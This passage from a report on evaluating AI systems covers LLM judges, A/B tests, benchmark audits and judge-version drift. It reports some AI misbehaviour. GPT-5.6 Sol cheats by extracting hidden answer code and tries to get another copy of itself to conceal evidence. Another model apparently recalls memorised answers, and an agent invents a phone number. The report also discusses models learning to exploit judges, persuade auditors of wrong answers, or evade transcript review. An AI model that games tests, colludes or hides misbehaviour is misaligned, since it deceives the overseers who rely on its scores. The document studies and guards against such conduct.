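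Pooling different kinds of change can produce a correlation between score and outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose small edits to a prompt barely affect the score or the outcome, while replacing the model usually raises both. The pooled data will show a strong correlation, even if the score is useless for separating good edits from bad ones, or good replacements from bad ones. In one of Schultzberg's constructed cases, the squared correlation is zero within each of two kinds of change but 0.81 when they are pooled. Evidence that a benchmark ranks very different models correctly is therefore a poor reason to trust it for small improvements to one model.

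Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of A/B tests by a news website. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. After the correction for noise, the squared correlation was only 0.023. Under the rule, a headline would have shipped without an A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points. The maximum possible rise was 100, so every change was sent to an A/B test.

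This shows that the rule can detect a useless surrogate, but it is weak evidence about AI judges in general. A clear headline may satisfy readers' curiosity without a click, so the judge was rating something quite different from the outcome. The method also suits a company that makes hundreds of small, comparable changes better than one that releases a dozen models a year.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines using a language model to simulate the users in an A/B test. On data from the same archive, the model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect that the tested changes had on people. Calibrating the responses against human data recovered the rest.

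The calibration depends on two assumptions. The first is that, once the simulated response and the user's characteristics are known, the change has no further effect on what real users do. The second is that simulated and real responses are related in the same way for the new change as for the old ones. Past data can only partly test these assumptions. Persson and colleagues conclude that a company still needs outcomes from real people for a new kind of change.

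### A judge that is less accurate on one version

If the judge is more accurate on one version than the other, the measured effect can also have the opposite sign from the real one, as happened with the two models on biology questions in the section on human labels.

Suppose the developer tests an old version and two possible replacements, A and B, on 1,000 tasks each. The judge passes 95% of the old version's correct answers and fails 90% of its wrong ones. Replacement A writes shorter answers, and the judge passes only 85% of its correct ones. Replacement B gives more convincing explanations for its wrong answers, and the judge fails only 75% of them.

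| | Old version | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 640 | 580 |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 570 | 544 | 551 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 40 | 36 | 105 |
| Judge's score | 61.0% | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| Real change from the old version | | +4 points | −2 points |
| Change in the judge's score | | −3 points | +4.6 points |

The developer would discard the better replacement and release the worse one. Schultzberg's formula separates the real change from the distortion:

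change in score = J × (real change) + (change in sensitivity) × p − (change in specificity) × (1 − p)

Here J is Youden's J for the old version (0.85), and p is the new version's true pass rate. Replacement A gives 0.85 × 4 − 10 × 0.64 = 3.4 − 6.4 = −3 points, and Replacement B gives 0.85 × (−2) + 15 × 0.42 = −1.7 + 6.3 = +4.6 points.

If the judge were equally accurate on both versions, the last two terms would disappear. But a small difference in accuracy can reverse a small effect. In Schultzberg's example, a 3-point drop in sensitivity turns a real 2-point gain into an apparent 0.25-point loss. The developer therefore needs human labels on answers from both versions.

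### Why drift becomes invisible without random audits

Once the support company adopts the ship/test/kill rule, it measures outcomes only for changes that go to an A/B test. In the earlier example, those are the changes that move the score by −3.0 to +2.9 points. If the team later finds ways to raise the score by 4 points without helping customers, the company will ship those changes without measuring their effect, and the remaining A/B tests may not reveal the problem.

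Schultzberg's remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on a random fraction of the changes that the rule would ship. These audits don't delay the release, because they can run while most users already have the new version. As with human labels, the sample has to be random.

In the preprint's simulation, the company considers 150 changes in each period and ships about 19. From the seventh period onwards, large gains in the score no longer bring gains for users. Without audits, 31% of the shipped changes have no benefit or cause harm, although the rule was supposed to guarantee at most 10%. A statistical monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulated runs.

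When the company audited 40% of the changes it was about to ship, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods, or roughly 27 audits. The average number of harmful changes shipped after the relationship broke fell from 59 to 23 per run. A 40% audit rate is high, and a company that audited fewer changes would take longer to notice the problem. Schultzberg leaves the best rate open because it depends on how much harm a bad change does and what a test costs.

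A developer that releases models based on a proxy score has the same blind spot. If it studies customer outcomes only when a score looks doubtful, it won't learn how customers fared with the versions whose scores rose most, which are also the most likely to have exploited the judge. It can avoid this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the previous version after some of the releases it was confident in.

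### Single tasks in the real world

An A/B test needs many users and a countable result, and neither is available when testing whether an AI agent can carry out a project that takes days. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes studying a few such projects closely. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on a long, messy task, usually with real services and people. Humans may help with obstacles unrelated to the capability being tested, and researchers read the agent's logs instead of relying on one score. Earlier examples include an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop.

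Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 by asking it to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of login details it had been given. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

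Apple's approval is external evidence, but it turned out to be a coarse measure of quality, since a record of success or failure would have left out several problems. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form when it could have asked for one.

A single success is too small a sample to show that an agent is reliable, since an agent that can publish an app only one time in twenty might still succeed on its first attempt. Results can also vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents, which makes the method unsuitable for ranking models. Kapoor and colleagues accept both points. They aim to find out what an agent can do under favourable conditions, as an early warning of what may soon become common. One success is good evidence of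 what an agent can do, as long as the researchers also report how many attempts failed.

Other objections concern how to interpret a run. The more people help the agent, the harder it is to say what it achieved, and deciding whether the software or the agent caused a crash takes judgement. The experts who have to assess the result may miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. An agent that can search the internet may find a published solution, so the same task may be easier a year later. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance which capability a task is meant to test, recording every intervention, publishing the logs and reporting the cost. These steps let other people check an interpretation, but they don't make two runs comparable.

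Open-world evaluations can also show that a proxy score understates a capability, the opposite of the errors in METR's study. An agent may fail a benchmark task because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and a person who removes the obstacle may find that the agent can do the rest. Such underestimates matter most when a developer uses the score to argue that a model is safe.

A small version of this method would give the data-analysis model a customer's complete monthly report, with the original files and access to the staff who normally answer questions about them. Five such reports would be too few to show whether accuracy had risen by 3 points or 15, but they could show that the model never asks which currency a column is in. The developer could then write anchor tasks to measure how often not asking leads to a wrong result.

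## Periodic expert audits of tasks, grades and transcripts

When a model fails a task, either the model or the task may be at fault, but the score is the same in both cases. Experts can find out which was at fault by auditing a sample of the tasks, grades or transcripts (step-by-step records of what the model did). A developer should report each type of audit separately, because an evaluation can pass one and fail another.

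| Audit | Question | A failure in the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answer keys | Could a competent person reach the listed answer from the information given? | The answer key ignores a currency conversion |
| Grades | Did correct answers pass and wrong ones fail? | The judge passes a wrong margin of error |
| Transcripts | Did the model earn its score with the capability being tested? | The model found the answer key in a folder and copied it |

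All three can follow the same procedure:

1. Draw a random sample to estimate the error rate and a targeted sample to find as many errors as possible. Good targets are tasks that every model fails, tasks that only weak models pass, and suspiciously quick successes. Keep the results of the two samples apart.
2. Have two experts review each case independently. They should attempt a task before seeing its answer key, and record their verdict before seeing anyone else's, including an AI's.
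3. Hide some cases with known errors in the sample to measure how many the experts miss.
4. Have a third expert settle disagreements, with "unresolved" as a permitted verdict.
5. Publish the corrections under a new version number and rescore every model's saved answers.

Double review helps only if both experts know the subject. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on fact-checking AI-written research reports, describes a pilot study in which second reviewers from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first. This raised agreement without necessarily making the verdicts more accurate.

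If the two reviews are independent, their overlap also gives an estimate of how many errors both experts missed. Suppose one expert finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second expert found 12 of the first expert's 20, or 60%, so the 15 errors the second expert found are probably about 60% of all the errors. That makes about 25 in total. Together the experts found 23, so both missed about two. If both experts tend to overlook the same kind of error, the true total is higher.

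### How many clean cases an audit needs

Suppose experts check n randomly chosen tasks and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, a clean sample would have a probability of (1 − p)^n. The developer can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p if this probability is at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The value of n is 59 for an error rate of 5% and 299 for an error rate of 1%. The table also shows how many tasks the experts must check if they find one or two errors.

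| Errors found | Tasks needed to claim a rate below 5% | Tasks needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The developer has to choose a row before the audit starts, because adding tasks after each error until the sample passes would reduce confidence in the claim below 95%. The smallest sample, 59 tasks, is risky because it will contain at least one error 45% of the time even if only 1% of all the tasks are wrong.

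The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the experts notice every error. Fifty-nine transcripts from only six tasks violate the first assumption. If experts catch only 60% of errors, a clean sample of 59 shows only that the error rate is below about 8%, and the developer needs 99 clean cases to claim an error rate below 5%. An audit also covers only the batch it sampled, so a developer whose model writes new tasks every round needs a new sample each time.

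### Flawed tasks in well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark used in METR's study of software maintainers, had passed a human review before its release in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, with three checking each problem. Epoch later estimated that 5–10% of the problems still contained errors.

OpenAI looked again when the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The February audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138:

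- In 35.5%, the tests require details that the task never mentions. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the task description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% have various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. This is well above Epoch's estimate, although the two organisations may have counted different faults.

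Auditing only the problems that models failed also affects which faults the audit finds. Problems with tests weak enough to accept an incomplete solution will seldom appear in the sample, because models usually pass them. The audit therefore finds mainly the faults that make models look worse than they are. A developer whose own models compete on the benchmark has an incentive to audit only failures, so it should sample successes too.

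OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then also audited it in July and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

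The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI process. Some broken tasks do let models pass. The best model had scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

Using AI affected this audit's independence more through the choice of tasks than through the verdicts. The engineers formed their own judgement before seeing the AI's analysis, which helped protect their verdicts. But the filter chose which tasks they saw, and the detailed review did not cover the other 445. If the engineers had also checked a random 59 of those and found them all sound, at most about 22 of the 445 were likely to be broken, which would put the total between 34% and 37% by the engineers' standard.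 Including some tasks that the filter had cleared would also have shown how often the engineers call a sound task broken.

The audit of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, also began with AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The revised version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". The benchmark checks only the final answer, so one small error in the answer key can cause it to mark every correct solution wrong.

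The final figure was higher than the share first flagged, which suggests most of the flags were correct, though the two figures may cover different kinds of error. AI assistance made it practical to search hundreds of problems that each take an expert hours or days to solve. It is less useful for showing that no errors remain, because the reviewing model may share the answer key's errors. Experts therefore still need to check a random sample of the problems the AI did not flag.

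Publishing a few problems lets outsiders find errors in them. FrontierMath's first public example contained a formula that made no sense. The online post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts how a reader, apparently the first to do so, reported the mistake and the problem's author confirmed it. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which is another reason to have it checked by people unconnected to either organisation.

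### Finding and fixing grading errors

A sound task can still have a faulty grader. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists two cases from 2025. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

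It is better to find the bug behind such errors and regrade the answers than to correct their average effect with a calibration set. Auditors should therefore record the cause of each wrong grade as well as the error rate. If eight of ten wrong grades have the same cause, one repair will fix most of them.

The sample should include both passes and failures. If experts check 59 random passes and 59 random failures and agree with every grade, the developer can conclude, with 95% confidence for each group, that at most 5% of its grades are wrong. Checking only passes, as METR's maintainers did with code that had passed its tests, can only lower a model's score.

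### Letting a model challenge the answer key

As models improve, they will sometimes be right when the answer key is wrong. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol called audit-then-score that uses these disagreements to correct the key. It works as follows:

1. A model gives its own verdict on every item in the current key.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits a challenge with evidence.
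3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons recorded in the key, and accepts the challenge if its evidence is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key, which is then used to score the model.

They tested it on claims from AI-written research reports. PhD-level experts labelled claims from their own fields as supported or unsupported by the scientific literature. The claims included 143 hidden ones with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of these. Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then audited challenges from three increasingly capable AI agents, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

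Some of this improvement may have other causes. The experts saw the same claims in every round, so seeing them again may have helped. They may also have become more suspicious, which would raise their scores because an expert who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The final accuracy is higher than that, so suspicion alone can't explain the result.

Huang and colleagues also report how the experts responded to the AI's verdicts. The results match the first round of auditing when the percentages are converted to numbers of claims.

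| Before the audit | Hidden claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted 80% of the correct challenges and 17% of the wrong ones. There were only 23 wrong challenges, so the true acceptance rate for those could be anywhere from 5% to 39%. The experts corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the AI had both got wrong, because the AI didn't challenge answers it agreed with.

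Accepting one wrong challenge in six did little harm here because the original labels were so poor. With a better answer key, the same auditors could do more harm than good. Suppose a key for 1,000 tasks has 60 errors. A model gives the correct answer on 35 of those tasks and repeats the key's mistake on the other 25. On the 940 tasks where the key is right, it answers 740 correctly. Its true accuracy is therefore 77.5%, but it scores 76.5% against the original key.

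The model's answers differ from the key on 235 tasks, but only 35 of those answers are right. If the auditors accept 80% of the right answers and 17% of the wrong ones, they remove 28 errors from the key and add 34. The key then has 66 errors instead of 60, and the model's score rises to 82.7%, five percentage points above its true accuracy. The next model loses a point wherever it gives a correct answer that the auditors replaced.

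If developers train models to win challenges to the answer key, the models may learn to persuade auditors of wrong answers instead of finding errors in the key. To reduce this risk, a developer can hide from auditors which answer is the current key, require evidence that auditors can check themselves, and insert some false challenges to measure how often auditors accept them. The developer should also audit a random sample of the answers on which the model and the key agree. To stop a model from benefiting from its own persuasion, the developer can score it on a key that leaves out the changes it proposed, unless additional experts have confirmed them.

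As safeguards, Huang and colleagues keep testing the key on the hidden claims, record every change, and plan a new expert audit once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. They also tried accepting a change only if an AI auditor agreed with the expert. The final accuracy was 90.2% instead of 90.9%, a difference of one claim.

Building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the test portion, the original labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and three rounds of auditing took the rest. The number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. Auditing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round would have given a final accuracy of 89.5%, while auditing a quarter would have given 76.2%.

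For future versions, Huang and colleagues plan to have AI agents do most of the auditing, with experts checking periodically. In their tests, AI auditors produced better labels than the agents they audited had given on their own. However, most of the hidden claims contain planted errors, which may be easier to catch than the mistakes that AI systems naturally share. If models both create and judge the challenges, the answer key will gradually come to depend on the models' own judgments, with the experts' checks as the only remaining source of external ground truth.

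### Whether the model earned its score

A correct answer to a sound task can still be misleading if the model got it in the wrong way. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

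The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | outside the range that METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the usual rule, which does not count cheating as success, puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Someone who saw only which tasks the model passed would have reached the highest estimate and seen no sign of a problem.

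None of the rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding loopholes. Leaving it out removes the task from the evaluation, and the tasks on which the model cheated included several long ones that provide the most information about its limits.

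METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

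Transcripts can also reveal memorised answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had been added to the software around that time. Checking only the grade would have found nothing wrong, because the code passed the tests.

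Reading every transcript is impractical when a single run can involve thousands of steps, so developers use AI to search them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the search is for and checking that the logs are complete, including all the instructions the model received. The developer then defines the target behaviour precisely and compares the AI's labels with human ones on transcripts not used to develop the definition. Finally, the developer counts how often the behaviour occurs in passes and in failures, because cheating that occurs almost only in failed attempts does little to inflate a score.

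In the running example, the model passes 8,500 of 10,000 AI-written tasks in the last round. Suppose an AI search flags 400 of these passes as shortcuts. Experts read a random 100 of the flagged transcripts and confirm 80, which implies about 320 real shortcuts. They also read a random 300 of the 8,100 unflagged passes and find six more shortcuts. That rate is only 2%, but across all the unflagged passes it implies about 162 more shortcuts, for an estimated total of 482.

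Counting the shortcuts as failures lowers the pass rate from 85% to 80.2%, while excluding those tasks lowers it to 84.2%. The three rules differ less here than in METR's case, where cheating affected the few long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. The total number of unflagged shortcuts is also uncertain. Finding six in 300 transcripts gives a 95% interval of about 60 to 350, so the developer should read more unflagged transcripts before relying on the total.

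Transcripts can show that a score is too low as well as too high. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. After two AI judges reviewed the logs, the researchers checked each task by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50: nine where the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions, and eight with database or grading errors.

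The researchers measured success by pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average over 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Agents would score this low on impossible tasks, but also on very hard ones, so the result depends on how well the researchers checked each task. Another team had found many of the same faults earlier, which makes the researchers' judgement more credible.

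The logs also revealed a difference that would matter to an airline choosing between two agents. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but on 13 sound tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

Using AI to read transcripts brings back the original problem, because someone has to check the AI reader. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. This is plausible for a copied answer key, but less so for a subtle error in reasoning. As with AI judges, the developer can use human labels on a random sample to correct for the AI reader's mistakes.

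A clean transcript is weaker evidence of good behaviour if models learn to hide what they are doing. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is reassured that OpenAI caught such behaviour, and partly credits the company's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. But METR would be more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

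### When experts disagree or change their standards

Some cases have no agreed answer. First Proof tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, and mathematicians grade the proofs. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten questions in the second round basically right. A chart from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences shows each reviewer's grade separately and marks answers that would be publishable after minor revisions. Readers can see whether a total depends on one lenient reviewer or on how much a missing citation counts against a proof.

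A developer can also report the range of scores that the disputed cases allow. Huang and colleagues compared their AI fact-checker with SciFact, a public set of scientific claims. The fact-checker's verdicts differed from 29 of 188 labels, giving it an accuracy of 84.6%. In 12 of those cases, SciFact's evidence did not support its label. In the other 17, experts compared the AI's reasons with SciFact's without knowing which was which. They favored the AI in four cases and SciFact in six, and could not settle the remaining seven.

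Huang and colleagues estimate from this that the AI's accuracy was really 94.7%. They count it as right in all 12 cases with poor evidence and in 40% of the remaining 17. But a badly supported label can still be correct, and the seven unresolved cases might not split in the same way as the resolved ones. Counting only the four cases that the experts decided in the AI's favour gives 86.7%, and adding the 12 and the seven gives 96.8%. Reporting a range of 87% to 97% reflects this uncertainty better than a single number.

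An answer can also go out of date. SciFact labels as correct the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in adults. A 2011 study supports it, but later research with longer follow-up found a modest increase in the risk of cardiovascular disease. Each entry in an answer key should therefore have a date and a source, so that auditors can tell an old mistake from a change in the evidence.

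Experts' standards shift too, and this can look like a change in the model. When Huang and colleagues asked their experts to label the same claims again about a month later, 92.7% of the verdicts stayed the same. Such random changes largely cancel out, but a general move towards stricter grading would not.

To detect a change in the experts' standards, the developer can mix 100 previously graded answers into each new audit without telling the experts which they are. Suppose the experts passed 70 of them last year and pass 62 now, failing 11 they had passed and passing three they had failed. The net change of eight is 2.1 standard errors, so the experts have probably become stricter. The developer should then have the same experts grade saved answers from the old and new versions of the model before concluding that the model has got worse.

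## Finding out why proxy and anchor disagree, and what to do

A gap between a proxy score and an anchor score can have several causes, including stricter experts, and each needs a different response. For example, if the tasks have become easier and a developer recalibrates the judge, the gap will close but the tasks will still be too easy. The developer can separate the causes with tests that each change one thing and hold the rest constant. Several of these tests use a frozen bank, a fixed set of old answers saved with their original grades.

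| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate an interval for the change in the gap, then measure both scores again on new tasks from the same sources | The interval includes zero, or the gap disappears |
| The two sets measure different things | Run an old model on the new AI-written tasks, and compare the sets only on kinds of task that both contain | The old model does better on the new tasks than on the old ones, or the gap disappears |
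| The judge changed | Have the current judge regrade the frozen bank | The grades differ from the saved ones |
| The model learned to exploit the judge | Have experts grade old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them | The judge passes a larger share of the new model's wrong answers |
| The anchor tasks leaked or wore out | Run the model on a sealed batch of anchor tasks | The model does much better on the batch in use |
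| The human raters' standards moved | Have the raters grade old items again, mixed in with new ones | Their grades differ from their earlier ones |

The direction of a gap rules out some of these explanations. In the running example, the proxy score rose by 15 points and the anchor score by 3. A leak raises the anchor score, so it could only have made this gap look smaller. Stricter raters could have widened it, but only if people graded the anchor answers by judgment rather than against a fixed key.

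Regrading the frozen bank early makes sense because it takes no expert time and other tests depend on it. An old model's score on new tasks can be compared with its earlier score only if the judge hasn't changed.

### Separating a changed judge from changed answers

Suppose a developer replaced its judge between an early and a late version of its model. It reported the old judge's score of 62 for the early model and the new judge's score of 74 for the late one. To find out how much of the 12-point rise came from changing the judge, the developer has both judges grade both models' answers.

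| | Early model | Late model | Change in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 62 | 70 | +8 |
| New judge | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| Change of judge | +4 | +4 | |

The new judge scores the same answers 4 points higher, so 4 of the 12 points came from changing the judge and the other 8 from changes in the answers.

The split is clean only because both judges put the late model 8 points ahead. If the new judge had given the late model 78, the answers would account for 8 points by the old judge's grades and 12 by the new judge's. The grades alone wouldn't show whether the new judge was better at recognising good work or more easily misled by the late model's style.

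If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, the developer can have the new judge regrade the early model's saved answers. That gives three of the four scores (62, 66 and 74), enough to separate the 4 points due to the change of judge from the 8 due to the change of model. The developer can't check whether the old judge would also have shown an 8-point gain.

The same approach works when the tasks have changed too. In the running example, the developer might find the following:

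| Model | Tasks | Judge | Score | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | First round | Original | 70% | |
| First round | First round | Current | 73% | Judge, +3 |
| First round | Last round | Current | 77% | Easier tasks, +4 |
| Last round | Last round | Current | 85% | Answers, +8 |

Experts then grade a sample of both models' answers to the last round's tasks. Suppose they find that the judge overstates the new model's pass rate by 5 points more than the old model's. That leaves 3 points of real improvement, the same as the rise on the anchor tasks.

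### Why the remaining 8 points need a human check

In both examples, the late model's answers earn grades 8 points higher, but they may not be better. If the developer used the old judge's grades as the training reward, the model may have learned to exploit a weakness in that judge, as in the runs with a rising exploitation rate. A new judge from the same family could share the weakness and produce the same false gain.

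If experts passed 60% of the early model's answers and 63% of the late model's, only 3 points of the 8-point gain would be real. Telling a 3-point gain from an 8-point one with 80% power takes about 1,500 human labels per model, or about 900 if the judge's ρ² is 0.4. Comparing the two models on the same tasks requires fewer labels.

Successive versions of a model are also hard for a judge to rank because they are so similar. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed conference paper, compared eight automatic evaluations with human votes on Chatbot Arena. One was the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's and the score is how often the model wins. The table shows how well its ranking matched the human one. The last column converts Kendall's τ into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

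| Pairs of models compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.869 | about 93% |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.730 | about 87% |
| Less than 5 points apart | 0.517 | about 76% |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.196 | about 60% |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. Research papers that use this test typically report improvements of two points, so many of those improvements are only slightly better evidence than a coin toss. At the margins papers usually report, τ was below 0.4 for every evaluation with enough close pairs to test.

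Part of the drop would occur even with an excellent judge, because the human ranking is also uncertain when two models are nearly equal. But a developer choosing between such models faces the same uncertainty. By these figures, a model with an 8-point lead is probably ahead, but a correct ranking doesn't show that the true lead is 8 points.

### How judges differ between versions

Developers often assume that a newer judge will be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, an October preprint, tested this on a frozen set of 348 machine-learning research proposals. They had neighbouring versions of three open models grade the same proposals:

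- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) and more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43). The average barely moved.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each one, so someone who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong.

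An average doesn't show which of these problems occurred, so Zhang and Yang propose checking the new judge on about 50 human-reviewed items, which takes around 200 calls in total. If more than half of the items get the same score, or the judge barely separates good items from flawed ones, the developer shouldn't use it. If the ranking changes more than it does between two runs of the same version, the developer should regrade all the answers with the new judge or keep the old one. If the scores have only shifted, the developer just needs to recalibrate.

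Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the rule needs independent tests. When they applied it to a change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the rule's criteria for recalibration were met. Before recalibration, the two versions led to opposite pass/fail decisions on 33% of the larger set of proposals. Recalibration reduced this to 19%, which still leaves almost one decision in five dependent on the version.

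*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), also a preprint, found that strictness changed in all five of its comparisons between judge versions on student essays, by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. In one test, switching judges made a group of students appear to decline by 133 points, and calibrating the judges on essays with human scores reduced this false decline to 0.1 points. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest needed about 100.

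*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds no reliable change in accuracy between neighbouring releases of MiniMax judges, with a largest difference of 0.022. But equally accurate judges can still differ in strictness, so the developer still has to regrade the bank after an update.

All these comparisons used versions with different names. A provider could also change a model without renaming it. The preprint *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a possible case. An AI agent chose among 11 ways of answering and shifted towards those that GPT-4o, the judge, preferred. Liu measured how strongly habits learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones, and counted anything above 0.5 as strong. The average was 1.176 in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June, though the version name had not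 changed.

Liu blames a silent update, but the evidence is weak. The requests went through a third-party service, and a rerun through another reseller on June 27 found a strong effect again. Liu's small survey *Mapping the Evaluation Frontier* (2026) lists zero effect for that reseller, which contradicts the first preprint. The survey also reports that in the June runs the agent gave exactly equal weight to all 11 ways of answering. Even random verdicts would have changed the weights, so it seems more likely that the judge's verdicts never reached the agent. A frozen bank would have exposed either problem on the day it began.

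### Monitoring the judge without constant false alarms

A developer that grades new answers continuously can also keep regrading the bank of human-labelled answers. In the preprint *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regrades one of 200 such answers after every fifth new answer. The saved answers and their labels never change, so only a change in the judge can move the average difference between its grades and the labels. One monitor tracks this difference, and another tracks the scores of new answers. If both raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge, unless the alarm about new answers came much earlier.

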